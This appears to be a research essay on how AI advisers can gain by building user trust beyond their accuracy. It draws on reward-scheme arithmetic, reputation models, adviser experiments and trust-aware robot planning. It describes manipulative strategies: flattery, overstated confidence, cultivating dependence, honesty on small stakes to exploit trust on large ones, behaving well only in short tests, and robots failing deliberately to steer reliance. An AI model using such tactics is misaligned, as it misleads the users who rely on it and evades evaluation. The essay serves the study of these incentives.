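# How AI advisers can gain by building user trust beyond their accuracy

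## How an adviser can gain from being trusted

An adviser is a person or an AI system that recommends an action to someone who decides whether to take it. Examples include a financial planner, a navigation app, and a chatbot that answers questions about a rash. A recommendation has an effect only if the user follows it, so an adviser's influence depends on both the quality of its advice and the chance that the user follows it. An adviser that is rewarded when people follow its advice can therefore earn more by advising better, or by getting people to trust it more and check it less. These often go together because good advice tends to win trust, but if trust grows without the advice improving, the adviser can gain while the user loses.

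People who design AI advisers already treat the chance that users will accept its advice as part of an adviser's value. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, and that experts then sometimes reject accurate advice and accept mistaken advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) notes that an unreliable AI system, or one with goals other than its user's, can likewise do damage only so far as it persuades people.

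### Trust, reliance, deference and scrutiny

Trust is an attitude, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) defines as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the act of following the agent's advice. People can trust an adviser without relying on it, as when an operator trusts an autopilot but has no time to switch it on. They may also rely on an adviser they don't trust, as when a driver lost in a strange city follows a satnav they think is poor because they have nothing else. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to whether people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out in a review of 22 experiments.

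Overreliance means following advice when the user would have done better not to. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance is the reverse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Both can result from poorly calibrated trust. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. An adviser can also be well or badly calibrated, depending on how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

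Deferring goes further than relying, because the user replaces their own judgement with the adviser's without weighing the reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out and rejects a serious philosophical argument for deferring. The argument is that if an adviser reliably beats you on some subject, mixing your own reasoning into its verdict will lower your accuracy on average, so you should simply adopt the verdict. Lange replies that AI systems are opaque and show few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. Lange instead proposes that users treat the AI's output as one weighty reason among their own, and hold back from deferring when, for instance, the system has made the same error before or a comparable authority disagrees. The argument for deferring also assumes that the adviser is the better judge, which users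 can seldom check.

Scrutiny is the effort a user puts into checking advice before acting on it, and people often put in very little. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against its source. Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, so that figure alone does not prove misplaced trust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes stronger evidence from an experiment on medical questions, in which people with access to an AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research that people may also look less hard at an AI's reasoning when it reaches a conclusion they already hold.

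### Three ways of paying an adviser

How much an adviser gains from trust depends on what it is rewarded for. *Reward for being followed* is given whenever the user takes the advice, whatever the result. A salesperson's commission is similar. *Reward for followed success* is given only when the user takes the advice and the result is good, as when a racing tipster takes a cut of clients' winnings. *Reward for the user's result* is given when the user's result is good, whether or not the user took the advice.

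Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time (*a*), and the user, deciding alone, is right 75% of the time (*u*). Suppose also that the user cannot tell the adviser's good recommendations from its bad ones, and so follows both at the same rate (*f*). The adviser's average reward per decision is then *f* if it is rewarded for being followed, *f* × *a* if it is rewarded only when it is followed and right, and *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u* if it is rewarded whenever the user's final decision is right. The last formula also gives the user's overall success rate.

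| | Follow rate | Adviser's accuracy | Pay for being followed | Pay for followed success | Pay for the user's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.725 |
| More persuasion | 90% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.705 |
| Better advice | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.775 |

An adviser can be rewarded whenever the user follows its advice, only when the user follows advice that turns out to be right, or whenever the user ends up right. Under each of the first two rules, persuasion raises the adviser's reward by 80%, while the user ends up right less often. Better advice adds nothing to the reward under the first rule and 0.05 under the second, where persuasion adds 0.28. Only the third rule ranks the adviser's options as the user would.

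An adviser rewarded only when users follow its advice and succeed gains nothing when a user ignores it and does well, so the user's own good judgement has no value to it. The scheme can still look safe because the adviser also gains nothing from bad advice. Comparing a 40-point gain in persuasion with a 10-point gain in accuracy somewhat favours persuasion, but persuasion still adds more when the gains are equal. At the starting point, one extra percentage point of follow rate adds 0.007 to the adviser's reward, while one extra point of accuracy adds 0.005. Accuracy adds more once the follow rate is higher than the accuracy. For example, an adviser that users follow nine times in ten, and that is right seven times in ten, gains more from an extra point of accuracy.

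The assumption that users follow good and bad advice alike is pessimistic, since users who can tell them apart will lose less. Still, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something close to it in a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Varying how the AI presented its advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice.

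### Routes to a higher follow rate

An adviser can get users to follow its advice more often without improving the advice, for example by appearing authoritative. A health chatbot that prints reasoning steps above its answer looks like a specialist thinking aloud. Lack and colleagues argue that such displays encourage people to credit the system with understanding, although the printed steps may not match the process that produced the answer. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people relied on surface features of an explanation, such as quotations, while the coherence of the reasoning predicted whether the AI was right.

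Dependence develops more slowly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds it usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows the directions turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. An adviser can also make its advice harder to check. A shopping assistant might put a "buy" button beside the product it recommends and the customer reviews three screens away. An adviser can also overstate its confidence. A weather app might show "dry all afternoon" when its forecast gives only a 60% chance of that. Wolczynski and colleagues cite evidence that an AI's reported confidence affects how willing people are to accept its advice, but does not necessarily lead them to accept the right advice.

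An adviser can also flatter its users. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?*, a guide for ordinary users from an AI safety organisation, gives the example of someone who wants to quit their job and trade shares full time after three profitable months. A flattering assistant tells the user they have "a real edge" and urges them on. A useful one explains that three months is too short to tell skill from luck or a rising market, and asks about losses, taxes and savings. The flattering reply is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Flattery can be effective. When Jones and colleagues had advisers argue for particular answers to reasoning questions, flattery was more strongly linked with success than any other strategy.

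A surgeon may deserve both authority and confidence, so trust in an adviser should be judged by how it came about. *Earned credibility* is trust that exists because the adviser is accurate and honest, and that would fall if the adviser stopped being so. *Manufactured deference* is trust or reliance produced by means that would work equally well if the advice were worse, such as praising the day trader. Both raise the follow rate, so other measures are needed to tell them apart. Reputation is what users believe about an adviser's honesty and ability given its record. It should favour earned credibility, but formal models show that it does not always do so.

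Whether an adviser gains from cultivating reliance also depends on how long the relationship will last. In Oberman's model, the adviser chooses each round between the most helpful answer and a slightly less useful message that builds dependence. Its reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance on the assumption that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher. In the numerical example, a dependence-building message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 and closes 1% of the gap between current and total reliance. Each unit of reliance then adds one unit of approval in every later round, and the adviser discounts each round by 5% relative to the last.

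If the user starts with no reliance, one cultivating message adds 0.01 per later round before discounting. After discounting, the total is about 0.097 over fourteen later rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by sending it, and about 0.102 over fifteen. The best policy is therefore to answer helpfully every time in a fifteen-round session but to begin by cultivating reliance in a sixteen-round one, even though the adviser and its reward are the same in both. The link from reliance to approval is an assumption of the model, and Oberman did not measure it. If it holds, an adviser that behaves well in short tests may have reason to behave differently in a long relationship.

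### Trust as an instrument

Trust in these cases is *instrumental*, meaning the adviser seeks it for what it brings. Under the test in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), an AI agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its expected reward. A user's trust meets both conditions when the adviser can affect that trust and gets more reward if the user follows its advice.

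*Agent Incentives* (2021) analyzes a system similar to an adviser, one that recommends content and is rewarded for clicks. What the system shows users can change their opinions, which in turn affect what they click. The system therefore has an incentive to change users' opinions to get more clicks, even though nobody asked it to.

An AI adviser can gain from being trusted without malice or a conscious plan. Developers train many AI systems by strengthening whatever patterns of behaviour score well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training favours a pattern inside the system to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes that pattern to be selected. This can happen without the system having a coherent long-term goal. If confident, admiring replies get more approval, training will produce more of them. According to LawZero, approval is a common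 measure of success because companies can gather users' reactions cheaply, whereas finding out whether an answer was true or helped the user is slow and expensive.

### When people trust machines too little

In the worked example the user was the better judge, but very often the machine is better and people still reject its advice. Many drivers, for example, lose trust in a satnav over a wrong turn they would forgive in themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reluctance its name. In one of its studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own $1.38,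 yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. In three of the four studies that varied this experience, the effect remained significant even among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster.

Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In six experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Most of the aversion studies offered that same choice, which partly reconciles the two results. Experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

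Later reviews suggest that aversion to AI is real but modest and depends on the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, shrinking to almost nothing in the most recent years. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports on a second meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Robots drew the most negative responses in the first meta-analysis but relatively warm ones in the second. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a third, in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it but rated human and AI advice about equally when they only had to judge it. Ratings of an AI's advice may therefore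 overstate how readily people will follow it.

An adviser that builds trust helps people who rely on it too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages have different bases and can't be combined into a net effect, but they show that too little trust can be a problem as well as too much. In the worked example, if the adviser were right 90% of the time, raising the follow rate from 50% to 90% would raise the user's success rate from 82.5% to 88.5%. A rising follow rate therefore does not prove that an adviser is manipulating anyone.

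Evidence on how advisers respond to these incentives comes from formal models, experiments with human advisers, robots that account for human trust when they plan, and language models instructed or trained to seek reliance or approval. Evidence on users comes from experiments on when people trust an AI and from records of widely used assistants.

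## Models of adviser reputation and experiments with human advisers

Economists call advice *cheap talk* when the adviser can say anything without direct penalty and the listener cannot check it before acting. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's can then convey only a rough version of what it knows. The adviser in their model speaks once. If the two will meet again, and the listener sees how earlier advice turned out, the adviser has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to be honest. Later models work out how strong that reason is. In some, the adviser builds a reputation so that it can later exploit the listener's trust, while in others the wish to protect its reputation leads it to give worse advice.

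### Small stakes first, large stakes later

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a user who has to decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing its motives. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the user's interests, or an enemy, who gains from the user's mistakes. Either can promise to be honest, so the user can judge the adviser only by its conduct. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do this too, and Sobel describes the situations in which it benefits from using the reputation it has built to deceive the user.

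Suppose the user has to pick one of two shares on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each day one share will rise and the other will fall, and the adviser knows which. The user stakes £10 on Monday and £1,000 on Tuesday, and wins or loses the full amount. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the user loses and loses whatever the user wins. The user initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, and finds out each evening which share rose.

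Tuesday is the last day, so an enemy will lie. The user can work this out, but should still follow the advice if there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, because following it wins £200 on average and guessing wins nothing. An enemy that lies on Monday makes £10, but a friend would not have lied, so the user will know the adviser is an enemy and ignore it on Tuesday. If the enemy tells the truth on Monday instead, it loses £10 but makes £1,000 by lying on Tuesday.

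| Stakes | Enemy's choice on Monday | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10, then £1,000 | Tell the truth | −£10 | +£1,000 | +£990 |
| £10, then £1,000 | Lie | +£10 | £0 | +£10 |
| £1,000, then £10 | Tell the truth | −£1,000 | +£10 | −£990 |
| £1,000, then £10 | Lie | +£1,000 | £0 | +£1,000 |

When the small stake comes first, a friend and an enemy would both give good advice on Monday, so the chance that the adviser is a friend is still 60% afterward. When the large stake comes first, an enemy lies at once, so good advice on Monday proves that the adviser is a friend. In this example, an enemy tells the truth today only if it expects to gain more than twice today's stake later, because telling the truth means losing today's stake instead of winning it.

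A record of good answers to low-stakes questions, such as those about recipes and train times, is decent evidence that an AI assistant is competent. It is much weaker evidence of what the assistant will do when its maker stands to gain from a bad answer.

An enemy behaves differently when the user is more suspicious. Suppose the user thinks there is only a 30% chance that the adviser is a friend. If an enemy always told the truth on Monday, the user's estimate would still be 30% on Tuesday and the user would ignore the £1,000 tip, so the enemy would have given up £10 for nothing. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, an enemy tells the truth on Monday three times in seven. Good advice on Monday then raises the user's estimate to exactly 50%, and the user follows Tuesday's tip only 2% of the time. Suspicion protects the user from the large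 loss, but it also leads the user to ignore a real friend's most valuable advice almost every time.

### Lies that look like mistakes

A single lie ends the relationship in this example because a friend never gets the answer wrong, but real advisers sometimes do. In Bénabou and Laroque's 1992 model, the adviser's information is imperfect, so a wrong call may be a lie or an honest mistake. According to Morris (1997), who built on their work, a bad adviser in such a model sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

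An example with invented numbers shows why the deception can recur. Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time, while a dishonest one has equally good information but lies half the time, so it is right 50% of the time. The user again starts with a 60% chance that the adviser is honest. One wrong call lowers that to 37.5%, and two right calls then bring it back to 61%. Even at the low point, it is reasonable for the user to follow the next piece of advice, because it has a 61% chance of being right, which is better than guessing.

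Over a longer run, the user would notice that this adviser was dishonest. An honest adviser, which is right 80% of the time, would get ten or fewer of twenty calls right in less than one in 300 such runs. But an adviser that lies once in twenty calls is still right 77% of the time, and it takes many hundreds of calls to distinguish that from 80%. If it lies when the stakes are highest, the user can lose a great deal while its record still looks normal.

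### Honest advisers who hold back

Sobel assumed that a good adviser simply tells the truth, as did Bénabou and Laroque. Morris dropped that assumption in a paper published in 2001. The good adviser in this model cares only about the user's present and future welfare, but still has reasons to lie.

Suppose a client thinks there is a 60% chance that a stockbroker is honest. A dishonest broker has stock to unload and always says "buy". An honest broker has information that is right 80% of the time and reports it. The share is equally likely to rise or fall. If the broker says "buy" and the share falls, the client's estimate that the broker is honest drops to 23%. If the share rises, the estimate still drops, to 55%, because a dishonest broker would also have said "buy". Only saying "don't buy" raises the estimate, and it does so whether the share rises or falls. An honest broker who wants the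 client to listen next month may therefore withhold a good tip today, and may do so for the client's sake.

Morris shows that if today's decision matters enough to the user, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser always tells the truth. If it matters too little, the advice carries no information in any equilibrium. When little is at stake, an enemy is most honest, but a well-meaning adviser is most tempted to protect its reputation instead of telling the truth.

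Whether a good adviser has reason to tell the truth also depends on what kind of bad adviser users fear. The broker's problem arises because clients fear a bias in one particular direction. When users fear an adviser who is well informed but has different interests, with no lean towards any one answer, telling the truth helps a good adviser's reputation. When they fear one who is honest but incompetent, a good adviser holds back only surprising news. Morris gives the example of an investment adviser who hears good things about a crazy-sounding scheme. Poorly informed people hear such things more often, so passing the tip on makes the adviser look poorly informed.

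Some advisers have no stake in the decision and only want to look well informed. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) model such an expert, whose audience judges the expert's ability by comparing the report with what later happens. Being judged this way usually gives the expert a reason to misreport, even though the audience can check the report against the outcome.

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and a forecaster's own research points to 6%. The research is noisy, so the forecaster's best estimate is in between, perhaps 4%. The closer the research turns out to be to actual inflation, the better the audience will think of it. If the audience believes what the forecaster reports, the forecaster does best to claim that the research pointed to about 4%, because that is the forecaster's best estimate of inflation. The audience can work this out, so it stops taking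 the exact figure at face value.

In the main version of the model, the expert can send at most two distinct messages in equilibrium, such as "higher than expected" and "lower than expected". These convey the direction of what the expert knows but not its strength. Users need to know the strength to decide whether to check the advice, so the desire to look expert works directly against calibrated confidence. An exception is a symmetrical version where every outcome seems equally likely beforehand, so the expert has no common expectation to lean towards and can report truthfully.

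### When reputation keeps an adviser honest

All these models depend on users finding out what happened. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that their expert could convey nothing if the audience learned nothing more about the outcome after the report. A driver finds out within the hour how a sat nav's route turned out, but a user who asks an assistant about a pension or a career may not find out for decades, and even then will rarely know how the alternative would have gone.

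The adviser must also have more to lose later than it can gain now. Sobel therefore sees reputation as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. This seems to conflict with Oberman's model, in which a longer relationship makes it worthwhile to cultivate dependence. In the reputation models, however, trust rises and falls with results, so an adviser with a long future has to keep delivering good ones, whereas in Oberman's model reliance can grow without better advice, so a long future just gives the adviser more time to profit.

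### Paying for trust

In Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, trust is a number that the adviser can pay to raise. A user wants to estimate some quantity and begins with a prior guess, which has a weight of 1. The adviser's recommendation has a weight *w*, which depends on how precise the user believes the adviser to be. The user's final estimate is the weighted average:

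estimate = (prior + *w* × advice) ÷ (1 + *w*)

The adviser wants this estimate to land on a target. The target may be the truth, or it may be whatever suits the adviser's organisation. To hit it, the adviser has to overshoot, by an amount that shrinks as trust grows:

advice = target + (target − prior) ÷ *w*

With a prior of 0 and a target of 10, an adviser with a weight of 1 must say 20, since the average of 0 and 20 is 10. An adviser with a weight of 4 needs to say only 12.5. The user in this model treats the inflated figure as an honest but noisy reading and never notices the exaggeration, so either adviser can move the user's estimate to 10. As long as exaggeration carries no penalty and the user has no other source, extra trust doesn't benefit the adviser.

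Trust becomes valuable when something, such as regulation or professional ethics, stops the adviser from exaggerating. Suppose the adviser has to say 10. The paper measures the adviser's loss as the squared distance between the user's estimate and the target.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that would bring the user to 10 | 20 | 12.5 |
| User's estimate if the adviser has to say 10 | 5 | 8 |
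| Adviser's loss in that case | 25 | 4 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 cuts the loss by 21, so the adviser should pay for the extra trust if it costs 21 or less. In general, when the user has no other source, the most it should pay to go from weight *w* to a higher weight *v* is:

(target − prior)² × [1 ÷ (1 + *w*)² − 1 ÷ (1 + *v*)²]

This formula does not include the adviser's accuracy, so the adviser would pay the same 21 for trust whether 10 was the right answer or a sales target. If 10 was the right answer, the user also gains from the purchase. Liu and Sinchaisri mention certificates, explanation features and outside endorsements as ways to buy trust, and any of these might reflect real quality.

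The paper is mainly about users who may also ask a personal AI, such as ChatGPT, whose answer the adviser can predict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user asks the AI, and its answer is 0 and also has a weight of 1. An adviser who is free to exaggerate now has to choose one figure without knowing whether the user will ask the AI. If the adviser's weight is 1, its best choice is about 23, which moves the user too far if they don't ask the AI and not far enough if they do. Its expected loss is 3.8. If its weight is 4, the loss falls to 0.8, so even an adviser who can exaggerate freely now benefits from more trust.

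An adviser who has to say 10 should pay at most 21 for trust, but the same second opinion raises that limit to about 27. If the AI also says 10, the limit falls to about 15. A second opinion can therefore increase or reduce an adviser's incentive to build trust, depending on whether it contradicts the adviser. A later version of the paper moves the payment threshold to an appendix.

### Overstating confidence when ignored

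In the late 1980s, the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot worked out how an adviser should adjust its stated confidence to gain influence. They assumed that clients reward confident advice when it proves right and punish it when it proves wrong. An adviser that the client is ignoring has little to lose, so it should sound surer than the evidence justifies. An adviser that already has influence should sound less sure, so that it loses less influence if it is wrong.

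Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, tested whether people do this. About 120 people each played an adviser competing with a rival for a client, who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. Computer programs played the client and the rival. Each round, the client first chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second, and the share of black squares gave the chance that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and a confidence level from one to five. The client opened the urn that the chosen adviser had named, and everyone saw whether it held the coin.

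Participants overstated their confidence throughout, and did so more when the client had chosen the rival. The difference was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, and about a third of participants tended to sound more confident when the client had chosen them. Participants overstated most when they had been doing better than the rival but the client ignored them. Hertz and colleagues found this last pattern again in a live version with 48 people, in which humans played all three roles.

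The online participants received a bonus each time the client chose them, while those in the laboratory and the brain scanner received a fixed sum. The main results pool all the participants, so they do not show how much the bonus mattered. It was probably not essential, because Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022), in *Blend in or stand out*, repeated the task online with 65 people on fixed pay and again found that they overstated their confidence more when the client ignored them. People with high scores on a social anxiety questionnaire adjusted their confidence less.

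The game is a limited test of persuasion because, unusually, the client chooses an adviser before hearing the advice. A confident tone can therefore only affect later rounds. A chatbot user sees the answer before deciding whether to act on it, so overconfidence also has an immediate benefit for the adviser.

### Giving up pay to be chosen

A follow-up by Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues (2020), *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, used the same urn game but let advisers give up some of their own pay at the end of a round to raise the chance that the client would choose them in the next. Being chosen earned the advisers nothing, so they could make the most money by never paying.

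Most participants paid at least once. In the online version, 39 of 49 people did, in 12% of rounds on average. In the laboratory, 38 of 49 did, in 25% of rounds. Hertz and colleagues also ran a control in which people could pay only to find out whether the client had chosen them, without affecting the choice, and 32 of 50 never paid. The other 18 show that some people will use an option just because it is available, but the difference suggests that most of the paying in the other versions was for influence.

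The sums were tiny. Online, each decision to pay cost less than a cent on average, because only ten of the 130 rounds counted towards the final payment and paying in one of those rounds cost 10 cents. The experiment therefore shows only that many people place at least a small value on being listened to for its own sake.

Participants were most likely to pay after they had given correct advice and the client had ignored it. In another version, they had to decide whether to pay before seeing the result, and 35 of 53 paid at least once. Those whom the client was ignoring paid more often when the evidence was strong, and so when they were more likely to be right. Participants were mostly advertising good advice instead of covering up bad advice, although paying after a mistake would have raised their chance of being chosen just as much. Influence was tied to merit in this game because participants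 had their own sense of when they deserved it, and an AI adviser would have such a sense only if its training had produced one.

### Trading credibility against immediate gain

*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment with 690 people in which advisers, unlike those in the urn game, had a reason to want their clients to choose badly. Each group had five investors and one adviser. In each round, an investment had a quality from 0 to 5, which the investors could not see. An investor could keep 7 points, or invest and receive the quality plus the number of people in the group who invested. The adviser saw an estimate of the quality that was right 80% of the time, and sent everyone the message "Invest" or "Don't Invest".

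| Quality | Each investor's points if all five invest (7 if they don't) | Adviser's points if all five invest | Adviser's points if nobody invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 10 | 2 |

The adviser's temptation comes at quality 1, where full investment earns the adviser 8 extra points but each investor loses one. At quality 2, investors break even if they all invest and lose if any of them stays out. Groups played ten rounds without advice and then twenty with it. The adviser then moved to a new group for another twenty rounds, where the investors could see the adviser's record.

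Most of the 84 advisers in the four main versions of the experiment held back from recommending investment even when it suited them. In the first twenty rounds of advice, only 12 consistently recommended investing whenever their estimate was 1 or more, the point at which it suited them. Another 24 waited for an estimate of 2 or more, 20 were even more cautious, and 28 followed no consistent rule. Investors benefited, with the average number who invested falling from 1.9 before there was any advice to 0.8 afterwards when quality was 0 or 1, and rising from 1.6 to 2.9 when quality was higher.

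Advisers had good reason for restraint, because investors reacted to bad advice. After an adviser recommended an investment whose quality turned out to be 0 or 1, an estimated 0.7 fewer investors took part each of the next two times the adviser said "Invest". By the third time, the effect had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Advisers' reputations also followed them to their new groups. On average, 4.1 of the five new investors followed a recommendation to invest from advisers who had given no bad advice in their first group, compared with 2.9 for advisers who had given bad advice at least twice.

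That comparison could mean that careless advisers stayed careless. To check, Cooper and colleagues looked at bad advice that came from misleading estimates, which advisers received at random. Such advice also lowered trust in the new group. The loss of reputation was therefore real, but part of it fell on advisers who had only been unlucky. Unlucky advisers also lose reputation in models with imperfect information, where users cannot tell a lie from a mistake.

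In the groups that had been investing little before the advice began, advisers who waited for an estimate of 2 were more than twice as likely as other advisers to have above-median earnings. Advisers chose their own rules, so this does not prove that the rule caused the earnings. Better evidence comes from another version of the experiment, in which a computer said "Invest" at every estimate above 0, the rule that looks best for the adviser if investors always obey. Investors knew that the messages followed a fixed rule but not what it was. They followed the advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers in the basic version. After adjustment for differences in luck and starting conditions, the computer's rule earned the adviser no more than human advisers made.

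Of the changes meant to help advisers build credibility, only better information clearly worked. When the estimate advisers saw was right 90% of the time instead of 80%, investors followed the advice more often and both sides earned more, even after allowing for fewer mistakes. Showing investors that estimate afterwards, which should have exposed any lie, made no significant difference. Credibility in this game was mostly earned, and an adviser could raise it by being right more often.

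The game made that unusually easy, because investors learned the true quality after every round and played twenty rounds with the same adviser. Nobody could profit by investing alone, so an investor might also follow the advice just because the others would. In another version, the investors saw the same estimate as the adviser and so didn't need the adviser's information, yet on average four of the five still invested when the adviser recommended it, the same as before. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no one to coordinate with and may never learn whether the answer was right.

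Human advisers could also change their strategy. Many of those who followed no consistent rule seem to have pushed investment at first and become more cautious when investors stopped listening. The computer could not do this, and a trained model can do it only if the loss of trust affects it through its memory of the user or through further training. If developers score each conversation separately, the score doesn't reflect how a bad answer reduces trust in later conversations. Training then gives the model no reason to protect that trust, just as an enemy adviser has no reason to protect it in the last round.

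## Robots that plan around human trust

To manage its reputation, an adviser has to estimate how much people trust it and predict how its next action will change that trust. In 2018, roboticists described a machine that does both. Their work is the earliest direct demonstration that a machine rewarded only for outcomes will manage people's trust to improve those outcomes. The tasks were simple and the methods now look old, but the roboticists wrote down every reward and every assumption about how people behave, so readers can trace why a robot builds trust in one situation and destroys it in another.

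### Easy objects first

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, programmed a robot arm to clear a table with a person. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either relies on it by letting it continue or steps in and moves the object by hand. The two share a score, which rewards the robot's successes more than the person's interventions because a success saves the person effort.

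| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

A person who wants the highest score should let the robot take the glass only if they are confident enough that it will succeed. If they put the chance of success at *b*, letting the robot continue scores on average:

3*b* − 9(1 − *b*) = 12*b* − 9

Stepping in scores 0, so the person should let the robot continue when *b* is above 3/4. For the can, the average score is 2*b* − 4(1 − *b*), or 6*b* − 4, so the threshold is 2/3. The bottles have no threshold, because dropping a sealed bottle loses no points, so even someone who thinks the robot is clumsy has no reason to stop it from taking one.

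In the model, people follow this rule only approximately. The chance that they let the robot continue rises smoothly with the average score they expect, and is 50% at the threshold. Someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue about 14% of the time, compared with about 86% for someone who thinks it has a 90% chance.

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. In this "trust-POMDP", the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot updates its estimate of trust after each object, based on whether the person stepped in and whether the robot succeeded. It predicts how each possible action would change trust, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total score. The score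 includes no points for trust itself, so trust matters only because it affects whether the person steps in.

The predictions came from 222 people who did the task online and rated their trust after every object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. Failures reduced trust most when it had been high. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted the data slightly better than one that left it out.

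The resulting robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and reached first for the glass, the object worth the most points. In an online study, 201 people watched videos of one robot or the other and chose when to step in. Those with the trust-planning robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten with each version. Nobody in the trust-planning group stepped in for the can, and they stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Team scores were significantly higher with the trust-planning robot in both studies.

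Changing the order of the objects changed what people did, but their average trust ratings over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. One likely reason is that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so people who let the other robot take the glass at the start came to trust it quickly.

The robot never failed in these experiments, so people never needed to intervene, and their extra reliance on it was deserved. But success with plastic bottles is weak evidence of skill with wine glasses, because a robot that handled glasses badly could have had the same record. Sobel's model has a similar problem, in that early honesty can hide a bad motive.

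### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues next computed what the robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try would score an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the team does much better if the person steps in. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was most likely to stop it.

The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose. If the person lets it take the can, the robot infers that trust is high. It then deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person is likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

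Failing with three bottles gives up 0.9 points, while preventing one attempt on the glass saves 7.8. Failing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that the person steps in by more than about 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to raise that chance by about 38 percentage points, which helps explain why the researchers lowered the reward.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people. The result also depends on treating trust as a single number, so that dropping a bottle makes the person trust the robot less with the glass. Someone who judged the robot's skill with each object separately might conclude only that it was bad with bottles.

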